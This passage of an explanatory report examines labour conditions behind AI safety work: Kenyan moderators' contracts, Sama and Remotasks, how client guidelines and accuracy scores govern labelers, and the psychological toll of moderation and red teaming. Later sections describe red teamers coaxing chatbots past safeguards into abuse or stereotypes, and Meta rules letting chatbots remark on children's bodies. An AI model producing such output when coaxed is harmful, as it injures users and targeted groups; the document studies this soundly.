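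Five former workers, three from Teleperformance and two from Sama, sent requests between November 2024 and March 2025. Both companies at first replied that Kenyan law applied. Teleperformance made the workers use an online form and sent one of them a broken link. After repeated follow-ups, four of the five received documents their employers had never given them: a contract or appointment letter for each, and non-disclosure agreements for the two from Sama.

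The employment documents did not describe the jobs accurately. Teleperformance's documents listed one moderator as a "Swahili customer representative grade A". The company had told that worker that the job was only to translate text. Another worker, listed as a "customer service representative", handled calls for companies such as the retailer Zalando and also moderated content. Sama's contracts did not describe the tasks at all. One Sama worker had a separate "scope of work" that referred to helping "our community" but did not include the words "content moderation" or mention traumatic material. A worker with such a contract would struggle to prove later that the job involved psychological risk.

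The contracts gave employers wide flexibility over hours, bonuses and length of employment. They set a working week of 45 to 48 hours, in shifts that supervisors assigned, and Teleperformance could require more hours "based on business requirements". Bonuses of up to 20% of salary depended on targets that the contracts did not state. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year each time, then for a single week, and then extended it by three months.

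Sama's non-disclosure agreements bound workers for five years after they left. The agreements covered information about employees as well as business secrets, so a worker who discussed hours or performance standards with a union organizer risked breaching them. Sama could also seek a court order to stop someone from disclosing information.

Five workers cannot represent an industry, and the researchers do not claim they do. The workers also co-wrote the study and had already criticized their employers in public. But the companies wrote the contracts and supplied the copies, so the evidence does not depend on the workers' memories.

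### Two scores for Sama

Fairwork scores companies out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It awards a point only when it has enough evidence that the company meets the standard. Sama invited an assessment in early 2023 and let the researchers visit three of its offices in Kenya and Uganda.

Cant and colleagues found unpaid overtime, bullying and a "culture of fear" at Sama. Many workers were on one-month or three-month contracts, some on one after another for years, and knew they might not get another if they fell behind on targets. Sama's senior managers said they had not known how common one-month contracts were. Sama would have scored 0 out of 10 with Fairwork on these first results, but Fairwork gave it 5 after it made or promised 24 changes, including a living wage and longer contracts.

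A client's terms affect how secure a worker's job is. Sama promised to offer people on long projects a contract of at least a year, or one that ran to the end of the client's order if the client had no right to end or shrink the order early. Where the client kept that right, Sama would bear the risk of paying people it had no work for, which short contracts had shifted to the workers.

In its second assessment, completed in October 2025, Fairwork gave Sama a score of 3. The score fell because Fairwork had given credit for promises in 2023 but now counted only practices already in place, and it could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its earlier commitments. The fall does not mean that conditions got worse, and some had improved. Contracts now lasted as long as the projects, and Sama had stopped using software to monitor workers' screens.

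Sama lost one point because its living wage calculation left dependents out of the food budget, though it said it followed the Anker methodology, a standard way to estimate what a decent life costs in a particular place. It lost the other because workers on casual contracts did not get the same leave and health insurance as the rest. It still gave nobody a permanent contract, and workers whose contracts ran out could be "benched", or left waiting without pay for a new one.

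In the second round, Sama refused to let the researchers visit its offices or survey all its staff, so they found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. That method may overrepresent people with grievances, but it should have had little effect on the two lost points, which depend mostly on company policy.

### The closure of Remotasks

A crowdwork platform can cut off its workers faster than an employer can. Scale AI launched Remotasks in 2017 to build a worldwide pool of labelers, and its early growth depended on cheap labor, according to the Pulitzer Center. In early March 2024, Kenyans who tried to log in found that the site had blocked them. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* quotes an email that some of them had received the week before, announcing that Remotasks would discontinue operations in their location on March 8.

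Scale AI also closed the platform in Nigeria and Pakistan and stopped new sign-ups in several other countries. The company told Rest of World that the closures were part of "enhanced security protocols" and that an administrative error had kept workers from getting proper notice, according to a syndicated report by Gold.

Some workers lost money they had already earned. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own industry, collected accounts from people who could not withdraw their pay. The payment service AirTM froze their accounts over claims that they had improperly obtained money from Remotasks, and returned the money to the platform. Workers had also complained about lost pay before the closure. Ephantus Kanyugi told CBS News that the platform would close accounts the day before payday, citing a breach of its policies. Scale AI said it paid for all work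 done in line with its guidelines.

The security explanation has some basis, because platform accounts are sold on a black market. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group, run from a Kenyan phone number, that offered verified accounts for Outlier, another Scale AI platform. The seller claimed to have accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. But blocking whole countries shuts out workers who followed the rules, and it may increase demand for borrowed accounts.

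A Remotasks worker had only an account, which the company could switch off. Weak protection is common among such platforms. In a separate report on crowdwork, Fairwork (2025) found no evidence that most of the platforms it studied had a policy to ensure that every worker earned the local minimum wage.

### The case that the jobs help

In 2019 Mike Volpi, an investor in Scale AI, responded to complaints about pay by saying that labeling data in an air-conditioned internet café was a better job than "pulling a rickshaw". Sama made a more careful version of this argument and allowed economists to test it.

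Atkin and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's free training course, which took five hours a day for ten days. They assigned 281 applicants to a comparison group that got no training. Another 286 took the course but could not apply for jobs at Sama, and 548 took the course and got a referral to Sama. Because assignment was random, later differences between the groups should mostly reflect the program.

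After about two and a half years, the referral group was earning 37% more than the comparison group, which averaged 13,440 shillings a month. The earnings gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. The referral group's unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower. They also had more savings and rated their lives half a point higher on a ten-point scale. When Kenya introduced its Covid restrictions, the comparison group's income fell sharply but the referral group's did not, because Sama's work continued from home.

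The 37% gain is an average over everyone who got a referral, but only about half of them ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice as large.

Much of the earnings gain came from working more. The referral group worked 22% more hours than the comparison group. After adjusting for hours, its hourly earnings appear to be only about 12% higher. This estimate is rough because the averages include people with no job, but it is consistent with a labor market in which steady work is hard to find.

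Training alone brought no clear benefit. After 16 months, people who received only training were doing slightly worse than the comparison group, and the drop was statistically significant on a measure of earnings that gives more weight to people with little or no income. That drop had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers suspect that the course raised hopes of a technical job and that some trainees turned down other work while they waited for one. These results give a company that offers courses without jobs no basis for claiming the benefits Sama's recruits enjoyed.

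The trial is good evidence that a job at Sama was better than what these applicants would otherwise have had, but it is weaker evidence about safety labor, because the recruits tagged images and classified data for clients such as Google and Walmart. The study did not test whether people were better off taking a job that involved reading descriptions of child abuse. Most of the surveys also took place before the OpenAI project began.

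The trial also cannot show how many jobs the program added to the economy. Sama hired to meet its clients' orders, so some of the jobs that went to people in the trial might otherwise have gone to other Kenyans. IGC's *Matching digital service export jobs in Kenya* describes a newer trial, run with a recruitment agency, that randomizes which applicants appear on shortlists for several firms. The results should show whether the benefits extend beyond one unusually well-known employer.

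Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even in a deal that leaves both sides better off. A driver stranded in a desert who pays $5,000 for a tank of gas gains from the purchase but still has a complaint against the seller. The trial compared Sama's workers with people who lacked the job, so it does not settle whether the workers were exploited. It did not examine how Sama and its clients divided the money, whether workers knew what they were signing up for, or what happened to those who complained.

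The OpenAI contracts give better evidence of how the money was divided. Doubling the labelers' take-home pay would have cost less than $2 an hour before extra taxes. Adding a full $2 to the $12.50 in the illustrative example raises the cost of a label from $0.69 to $0.81, still far below the $2.22 at the richer country's price. If Sama alone had raised its price, it might have lost the order to a cheaper rival, but OpenAI could have required the higher wage in the contract.

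## How headquarters' rules reach the workers who apply them

The client writes the guidelines and includes them in its order, along with a price and a deadline. The supplier turns the guidelines into training and targets, workers apply the rules, checkers score the workers, and someone higher up settles disputed cases. The client can change a rule at any point, but the supplier and its workers can usually only ask for a change.

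### The client writes the rule

Guidelines turn a broad aim, such as keeping hateful pages out of search results, into categories a worker can choose between. In 2017 Google added a category, "offensive-upsetting", to its instructions for the people who rate its search results. According to Fortune (2017), it covered content that promotes hate or violence against a group on grounds such as race or nationality, as well as racial slurs, animal cruelty, child abuse, and instructions for human trafficking or violent assault. A few months earlier, Fortune had reported that Google planned to fix searches about the Holocaust that led to neo-Nazi and denial sites. Through the raters' data, the new category could also affect pages that none of them had reviewed.

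An internal Meta document of more than 200 pages set out which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's products. The news agency Reuters obtained it in 2025. Global News reported that the rules allowed a chatbot to comment on a child's attractiveness and to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, though they set a limit on sexual talk. Meta noted in the document that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". After Reuters asked about the document, Meta called some sections erroneous and removed them, but it did not revise every passage the agency had flagged, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*.

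Meta's old rules would have required raters to accept a reply that the company later disowned.

Some clients check their instructions before sending them out. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind worked with Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, to improve how it buys data work. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes a "good instructions" checklist and an updated ethics review, both of which DeepMind tested with two research teams before introducing them more widely. Such a checklist can catch confusing instructions but is less likely to catch clear ones that implement a bad policy.

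### The supplier turns it into training and targets

The supplier teaches workers the guidelines and decides, alone or with the client, how fast they must apply them. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that workers at Appen and Accenture had to rate answers from Google's chatbot Bard at great speed, using complicated instructions. The workers gave Bloomberg internal training documents containing those instructions.

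A supplier normally has no authority to redefine hate speech, but a time limit can change how moderators apply the definition, for example by leaving them no time to look for the context a rule tells them to consider. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes Kenyan moderators who had 70 seconds, later cut to 50, to read each item, find any violation, make a decision and apply the labels, however long the item was. The cut raised the expected pace from about 51 items an hour to 72.

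Sometimes the supplier only passes on the client's decision. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, employs people who rate answers from Google's Gemini models. Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, reported that the firm used to tell raters to skip any prompt that called for "critical expertise" they did not have, for example in coding or mathematics. In late 2024 GlobalLogic announced that raters should no longer skip prompts for lack of specialized knowledge, but should rate the parts they understood and note what they did not know. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that the change came from Google and raises the concern that Gemini might give ordinary users more inaccurate answers on subjects such as healthcare.

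Google could reasonably want some of these ratings, because a rater with no medical training can still tell whether an answer about a drug is readable or ignores half the question. But raters also score truthfulness, and someone who cannot check a dosage can say little about whether the answer is true. The note helps only if the people who use the ratings read it. Under the old rule, raters decided whether they knew enough to judge an answer, which they could do at least as well as anyone at Google.

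### The worker applies it

Workers usually have the formal authority only to pick a label. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes a task from fieldwork in which workers had to sort text as "Sexually Explicit, Suggestive, Non-Sexual". A worker who thinks that a passage comes from a sex education leaflet, and that this matters, still has to choose one of the three.

Workers also interpret the rules, because no guideline covers every case. The instructions that Miceli and Posada collected were often not in the worker's own language. Some Venezuelan workers ran them through Google Translate, and some wrote guides in Spanish to help colleagues understand the tasks and finish them efficiently. The client might never see these unofficial guides, and so might never correct their mistakes or learn from their good ideas.

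Workers may also be unable to decline an item. *Engineered precarities* (2026), which the German development agency GIZ produced with the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organization, draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three group consultations. One interviewee described content moderators who could not skip any of the "tickets" in their queue. The interviews are anonymous and mostly do not name employers, so they are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

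### Checkers score the work, and disputes go up the chain

Clients and suppliers check labels in two main ways. They mix gold items, whose answers the client has fixed in advance, into the ordinary queue without telling workers which they are. They also have a more senior person relabel a sample of finished work. A quality analyst at the supplier can overrule a worker's label, but the analyst applies the same guidelines, and only the client can change the answer to a gold item.

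A disagreement can then lead to an escalation or an appeal. In an escalation, the worker passes a difficult item to a team leader, who may send it to the client for a ruling. In an appeal, the worker argues that a label already marked as an error was right. Escalation helps the client find gaps in its rules, as OpenAI did when its researchers discussed disputed items and rewrote their instructions. An appeal mainly protects the worker and is harder to get. A participant in one of GIZ's consultations said that workers could not make even one mistake. GIZ also found that some platforms removed workers without a clear reason or a way to appeal.

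### What an accuracy score measures

The usual accuracy score is simple:

accuracy score = gold items on which the worker's label matches the client's ÷ all gold items the worker labeled

The score measures correctness only if the client's answers are right. Suppose a client tests two workers on 100 gold items, each either a threat or harmless. Ninety are ordinary sentences that the client has labeled correctly. The other ten contain the phrase "greet your brother for me", which people in one town use as a threat. The client's staff have never been there and labeled all ten harmless.

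Worker A comes from the town and recognizes the phrase. Worker B does not.

| | Matches on 90 ordinary items | Matches on 10 local items | Accuracy score | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 88 | 0 | 88% | 98% |
| Worker B | 85 | 10 | 95% | 85% |

Worker A is better than Worker B at both the ordinary and the local items, yet scores seven points lower. If the project requires 90%, A fails and B passes. Even a worker who made no mistakes would score only 90%. In general, if there are two possible labels and the client is wrong about a share *e* of the gold items, a perfect worker scores 1 − *e*.

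Worker A can raise the score by learning to answer as the client would. The client's dashboard would then show improvement, but the only worker who had noticed the threats would have stopped flagging them.

The client could find the mistake by looking at individual items. When workers from one town do well on everything else but repeatedly "fail" the same ten items, the most likely explanation is an error in the answer key. A client that looks only at each worker's overall percentage will miss that pattern.

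Scoring workers' accuracy by whether their labels match the client's makes sense for policy questions. If a platform allows swearing, a worker who labels a swear word as a violation has made a mistake, whatever the worker thinks of the policy. But the client can be wrong about factual questions, such as what a phrase means in a particular town, and the score still counts the worker's disagreement as an error.

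### Software that turns scores into shifts and pay

In Kenya, these scores can determine a worker's income. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) draws on direct contact with workers and a confidential survey distributed through Telegram and WhatsApp groups. The workers' employers tracked tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed, idle time and attendance, and used the results to decide shifts, bonuses, contract renewals and discipline. Workers had little opportunity to appeal.

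One former worker, whom AlgorithmWatch calls Vivian, said that even a disagreement with an automated quality assessment could affect bonuses, schedules and job security. Another, Aman, is from Ethiopia's Tigray region and had to review content about the war there. The software flagged posts that could have been hate speech or news reporting and required an immediate yes-or-no decision. Aman said this reduced reviewers' competency ratings and bonuses.

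AlgorithmWatch did not publish how many people answered its survey, so nobody can work out what share of Kenyan moderators face such penalties. The survey also spread through groups that may have attracted people with complaints. But GIZ's interviewees described similar speed and accuracy targets, and one mentioned a limit of 50 seconds per task.

Software does not always replace managers entirely. GIZ's interviewees described one firm where people assigned the tasks and another where a worker under strain could ask a supervisor for a lighter load. One interviewee had heard of a shift from human supervisors to more automation at a different content moderation operation. Supervisors can be as unfair as software, but a worker can explain to a supervisor why a post about Tigray took two minutes to review.

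### Why workers rarely object

Miceli and Posada studied three crowdwork platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina between 2019 and 2021. They analyzed 210 instruction documents, interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight people who commissioned data work, and tried some of the tasks themselves. They concluded that clients used the instructions to impose their own ways of interpreting data, mostly for profit, rather than draw on the crowd's varied judgment.

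Some of the instructions included threats that workers could lose access to a task or go unpaid if their answers fell short, sometimes under arbitrary definitions of accuracy. Other instructions prompted workers to think about what the client wanted. Many workers depended on the income and had few alternatives, so they avoided questioning the instructions. Miceli and Posada sometimes saw workers question tasks and help one another, but performance scores and the design of the task screens left workers little room to act on their doubts.

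Much of the work in the study involved self-driving cars, online shopping and search, although one platform also handled content moderation. The researchers found many interviewees through online worker groups and personal referrals, so some may have known each other. Still, the mechanism the researchers describe should apply at least as strongly to safety work, where disagreements over meaning are more common than in drawing boxes around cars.

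Red teamers can also be bound by lists of terms, even though their job is to find problems that nobody has anticipated. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. At one social media platform, a team of four divided up a list of keywords and checked whether a comment-writing bot used them. The team discussed only what was on the list. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand forbidden terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them.

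A test like this is easy to repeat and shows whether a product meets a particular rule. It would miss the threat about the brother's parking space because the threat contains no forbidden word.

Even when testers chose their own attacks, managers could limit how far they took them. One red teamer recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the defenders should win to avoid trouble later. Another team showed that it could break into the system behind a weather-prediction product, and its leaders angrily ordered it to stop. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it started just before release, when a serious flaw is most expensive to fix. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side.

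The sample is small, and more than half the participants had been red teaming for less than a year. Keyword lists also reflect Chinese rules on online speech. But managers outside China also want to avoid expensive delays, which gives their red teamers the same reason to hold back.

Gillespie and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, ask whose values determine whether a model has failed. They argue that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful. The companies' own employees usually have secure jobs, yet they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment or to raise concerns in public without breaking company norms or a secrecy agreement. The essay presents no new fieldwork, but it describes how social media platforms that first relied on their own engineers to judge posts often underestimated the harms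 that women and minorities faced.

### The case for central rules

That history also shows why companies wrote detailed rules. Gillespie and colleagues recall an early approach to moderation known as "Feel bad? Take it down", under which moderators relied on their instincts. Two people who posted the same sentence could get opposite results if different moderators reviewed their posts.

AI training adds another reason for consistency. If half the annotators label fictional threats as violations and the other half do not, the filter is trained on contradictory examples. Developers can learn from that disagreement if they record it, but they still have to choose what the finished product will do.

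The company also has legal duties that it cannot leave to a worker's discretion, most obviously those concerning child sexual abuse material. A clear prohibition from the start would have protected Sama and OpenAI in their dispute over illegal images, as well as the workers who had to find them.

Central rules can protect users from a moderator's prejudices too. A moderator from a country at war may understand a post better than anyone at headquarters but also want one side to win. A supervisor can check the moderator's decision against a written rule, and the moderator can cite the rule in their own defense when a user or manager objects.

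These are strong reasons for a client to decide what its product will allow, but weaker ones for it to decide what every sentence means.

### Decisions that could move to workers

Worker A in the example agrees with the client that threats are violations and disagrees only about whether the phrase is a threat. The client could let two or three people who know the local language settle that question, then correct the gold items for everyone. The policy would stay the same, and the labels would become more consistent with it.

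Posts like those Aman reviewed are harder, because it is difficult to separate a post's meaning from its place in a conflict. Giving one moderator the final word would bring back the risk of individual bias. A second reader with a different background could help, and the client would decide only when the two disagreed. If a client already pays for three readings of every item and adds a fourth for 5% of items, its labor cost rises by about 1.7%, or somewhat more if the disputed items take longer.

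Workers could also be allowed to skip items they think they do not know enough to answer. A client may worry that people will skip whatever is slow or badly paid, but it can send skipped items to someone else and investigate unusually high skip rates. Google's old rule for Gemini raters worked roughly this way. According to GIZ, a draft code of conduct from the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, includes a related right to opt out of explicit content.

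Red teamers could first run the client's standard tests, so that the client can compare results between models, and then spend part of their time on attacks they choose themselves. The developer would still decide what to fix before release. Managers would have to record the findings even when they decided not to act on them. Otherwise, the red teamers would again have to guess which results their boss wanted to see.

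None of this would do much if workers still lost money by objecting. A client could leave a challenged item out of a worker's score until someone had reviewed it, and restore any lost bonus if the worker was right. It could also not count the time spent on a challenge against the hourly target. Otherwise a moderator with 50 seconds per item would fall behind while explaining the client's mistake.

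## Psychological harm from reading and writing dangerous material

Content moderators and data annotators read or watch harmful material that other people or machines produced. Red teamers have to invent some of it themselves, often while playing an abuser or a victim. Several studies link moderation to high levels of distress, but there is much less evidence on red teaming.

Psychiatrists accept that viewing terrible things at work can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person has intrusive memories of a trauma, avoids reminders of it and is constantly on edge. The standard American diagnostic manual counts repeated exposure to the details of other people's traumas as a possible cause, but includes exposure through a screen only when it is part of someone's job. Most people who go through a potentially traumatic experience do not develop PTSD. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier,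 Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 4% do.

### The Kenyan diagnoses

The highest figures come from Nairobi, where Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who heads mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with PTSD and other conditions. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that a law firm filed the medical reports on December 4, 2024, in a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. The reports covered 144 of the 185 people in the case, and 81% of the 144 had severe PTSD, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Over 140 Kenyan Facebook Moderators Diagnosed With Severe PTSD*. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists generalized anxiety disorder and major depression among the other diagnoses.

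Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they stopped the work. In an affidavit quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya said many were "still in a precarious emotional state".

A doctor made these diagnoses, which most surveys don't include. But everyone in the sample was suing over the job, there was no comparison group, and the reports were evidence for one side. The moderators had also lost their income and gone through a long legal dispute, either of which can cause anxiety or depression.

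The choice of sample probably doesn't explain the whole result. About 117 of the 144 people in the sample (81%) had severe PTSD. If they all came from the 260 moderators who lost their jobs at Sama, and nobody else in that group had the condition, the rate would still be 45%. The bigger uncertainty is whether an independent psychiatrist would have made the same diagnoses.

### Surveys of moderators

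Researchers at Middlesex University in London surveyed moderators recruited through professional networks and social media, and encouraged them to share the survey with colleagues. Most respondents were women, and most lived in Europe. The team's main paper on the subject, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, reports that 188 people completed the CORE-10, a ten-question scale of psychological distress over the past week. About 53% scored above the cutoff for needing clinical care, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, and only 6.9% scored in the healthy range.

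The survey had no comparison group, and moderators who felt bad about their work may have been more likely to respond. It also did not record who employed them, so it cannot show whether outsourced workers fared worse. Gauthier and colleagues note that the same researchers found similar results among 160 moderators recruited through a technology company, which makes it less likely that the first sample was unusual.

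Gauthier's team, at the University of Washington, used questionnaires that screen for specific conditions. They first surveyed 166 moderators, reached by emailing contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines who were connected to a major technology company. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material and had about 13 unwanted memories of it in the previous two weeks. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the one for depression. This sample had no comparison group either.

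The team's second study did have one. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labeled data or did technical support and did not expect to see distressing material. The two groups were similar in age, education and income. Trained interviewers assessed everyone for psychiatric disorders, then did so again three months later. The first round produced these results:

| Measure | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
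|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5% (one person) | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 16% (three people) | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | 58% | 27% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking | 11% | 38% |

Neither questionnaire difference was statistically significant. The interviews also cast doubt on the PTSD questionnaire. Five moderators scored above its cut-off, but only one had PTSD when an interviewer assessed them. The 26% in the international sample comes from the same questionnaire, so it probably includes many people who would not be diagnosed with PTSD.

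Gauthier and colleagues also report a very large gap in interviewer-rated PTSD severity between moderators and the comparison group. The gap is less impressive than it looks because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, who included all 19 moderators but just one of the 26 people in the comparison group. The other 25 seem to have counted as zero.

The gap in current mood disorders comes from three people, and three months later the groups no longer differed significantly. The gap in past depression is larger, but nobody examined the moderators when they were hired, so some of those episodes may have come before the job. However, technical support can also be stressful, so the comparison may understate the effect of moderation.

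These American moderators also had unusually good jobs. More than half earned at least $90,000 a year, and 42% worked directly for a major technology company. Their low rate of PTSD can't be used to estimate the rate among people in Nairobi who had 50 seconds per item and a short contract. Together, the studies are good evidence that moderators are more distressed than most people, but they don't show how much of the distress the work causes.

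### Playing the abuser or the victim

Red teamers play roles as well as read what a model produces. Gillespie and colleagues describe a tester who takes on the persona of an online harasser or a sex trafficker, works out how that person would get past the model's safeguards, and judges the output. Some testers first have to study hate groups to learn how they behave. Others play vulnerable users, as Covalen's annotators did when they pretended to be suicidal.

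Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". They argue it can cause moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates a person's moral code. A moderator can blame whoever posted a video, but a red teamer who gets a model to write racist abuse has requested the text and worked hard to get it. One tester quoted by Gillespie and colleagues proposed the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

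Much of the argument rests on research in other fields. US veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers controlled for how much violence the veterans had seen. Some actors who played sick patients for medical trainees began to have symptoms in daily life similar to the ones they had acted out.

A closer parallel is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker, but still measurable, when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots do.

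Typing a prompt is very different from killing a person, and an experiment can show stress on the day without showing lasting harm. Most of the direct evidence comes from an interview study by Zhang and colleagues, in which red teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. They felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. Gillespie and colleagues draw on the same interviews, and the two papers share an author, Jina Suh, so their agreement adds little independent support.

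Pendse and colleagues also overstate the danger to moderators. They cite the Middlesex survey as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of respondents, but the correct figure is 34.6%, and 93.1% is the share outside the healthy range. They acknowledge that the crowdworkers in Anthropic's early red-teaming project felt positive about their tasks, which is a counterexample to their own argument. Role-play may well do a particular kind of harm, but nobody has yet measured how often it does or compared red teamers with moderators who see equally bad material.

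### Practices from other professions

Pendse and colleagues look to professions that do similar work for ways to protect red teamers. Actors use "de-roling", a routine that reminds them who they are apart from the character, and debriefing, in which they talk with others about how the role felt. A red teamer could do all adversarial testing under a separate name and computer profile, then discuss the session with colleagues in a different chat application. Some actors also think of the character as a friend from whom they borrow traits. The researchers acknowledge that few red teamers will want to think of a white supremacist as a friend, and suggest that they instead imagine a separate person who works alongside them.

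Seeing the same kind of suffering repeatedly can exhaust therapists and social workers, so researchers advise managers to give them a mix of cases. Red teamers could similarly rotate between subjects, which would also spare testers such as Covalen's from playing the same role for days.

War photographers and journalists sometimes treat distressing images like radiation, which does more damage as the dose builds up. Each person writes down their warning signs, such as drinking more, missing deadlines, crying easily or doubting the point of the work, and cuts back on exposure when the signs appear. Some also use a small ritual before looking at the images, such as imagining putting on a raincoat.

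These methods cost little and seem unlikely to do harm. But Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red teamers, and some depend on conditions that contractors may not have. For example, a worker with an hourly target cannot take time to step out of a role unless the employer pays for it.

### How sexual content ended up with women

At one Chinese technology company, managers gradually gave the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, according to a red teamer in e-commerce who was one of only two women Ren and colleagues interviewed. The team was mostly male when she joined. A male colleague who resigned told her that the images affected his sex life, and a manager said the work could damage men's health. Men who were uncomfortable moved to other tasks or left. Managers regarded women as more "stable" and less likely to quit.

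The same interviewee said that a meeting felt normal when a woman presented the pornographic material but slightly uncomfortable when a man did. This reaction may have made the arrangement seem natural. The account comes mainly from one person, so it shows how such a shift can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

Women in the Middlesex sample reported more distress than men, and nothing in the surveys suggests that women tolerate the work better. The managers recognized a hazard and responded by changing who was exposed to it.

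Most of the companies discussed in the interviews offered no formal psychological support. One tester recalled that managers gave some general guidance in meetings but left employees responsible for their own mental health. Workers looked after one another informally, and one felt partly to blame for the harm to colleagues.

### Red teaming stereotypes about one's own group

People who face a stereotype may be the best at noticing it in a model's answers, but testing for it requires them to prompt the model for insults about themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 current and former students of universities outside Seoul. South Koreans often regard these universities and their students as inferior.

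The researchers chose participants from 117 volunteers recruited through two online communities. They asked about earlier bad experiences with the stereotype and excluded seven people who showed signs of trauma. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express prejudice against graduates like themselves. Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. One used colleagues' accounts of finding work in wealthy neighborhoods to invent a conversation in which a parent mocks a tutor after an interview.

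Participants filled in psychological scales before and after the task. Distress and negative mood rose, and both effects were large by the usual statistical standards. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and rated their group's standing lower. Their individual self-esteem and positive mood did not change significantly, although a study of 20 people could easily miss a small change.

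Five participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some came to believe that the chatbot's insults were what society secretly thinks. Because the model had learned from so many people's writing, one said, "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me." A failed attack could be comforting, since the chatbot had refused to agree with the stereotype. But one participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having tried so hard to get a machine to call them inferior.

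The participants also benefited from the session, and 14 of the 20 thought it was too short. Many felt proud when an attack succeeded and believed that their experience had helped them find bias an outsider would miss. Most were willing to take part again. Several said they would now trust chatbots less, and some wanted to warn other people, particularly children.

Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of attacking one's own group from the effect of reading insults for 45 minutes. They also did not follow participants over time. The volunteers knew what the task involved, had passed a screening and would get full pay if they stopped early. Paid testers who do this every day without those protections could be worse off, and the pride might also wear off.

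The researchers suggest changing what counts as success. In the study, participants succeeded only when the model gave a biased answer, so they had to be hurt to do well. A client could also credit testers for recording good answers, which developers can use to train the model to reject prejudice more convincingly.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Exposure limits** make sense, but there is no good evidence for a particular number of hours. In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, people who saw distressing material every day reported more distress than those who saw it less than once a month. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between distress and hours of exposure per day. However, most of the moderators they studied spent about four hours or less a day on such material, perhaps because employers already limited exposure. The result therefore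 does not show that eight hours a day would be safe.

**Blurring and other changes to the screen** have some experimental support. Kim and colleagues cite research in which showing images in grayscale reduced the burden on moderators without impairing their judgment, while heavy blurring made it harder to assess the risk. Moderators also shrink videos or turn off the sound. These measures don't help annotators who have to read text or red teamers who have to write it.

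The evidence that **counseling** helps moderators is surprisingly weak. *Content moderator coping strategies*, another anonymous survey, found no link between wellbeing services and lower distress. Counseling could still help, since the most distressed moderators are probably the most likely to seek it, which would hide a benefit. A fair test would offer a program to randomly chosen moderators and compare them with the rest.

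The quality of counseling matters too. Some moderators fear that a company counselor will report them to their employer, and others don't want to upset the counselor by describing what they saw. In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence recommends teaching moderators about trauma and providing trauma-specific care, based on results in comparable professions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest training people to challenge negative thoughts, which were the strongest predictor of PTSD and depression symptoms in their samples. That link is partly circular, since thoughts such as "I'm a loser" are close to being symptoms of depression.

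**Support from colleagues** has the most consistent evidence. In both Middlesex surveys, moderators who talked to colleagues about difficult material were less distressed, as were those who got feedback on how their work helped users. The link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for colleague support, feedback and guilt over taking breaks. These are only correlations, and distressed people may withdraw from their colleagues. But employers can easily let moderators talk to each other and tell them what their work achieved.

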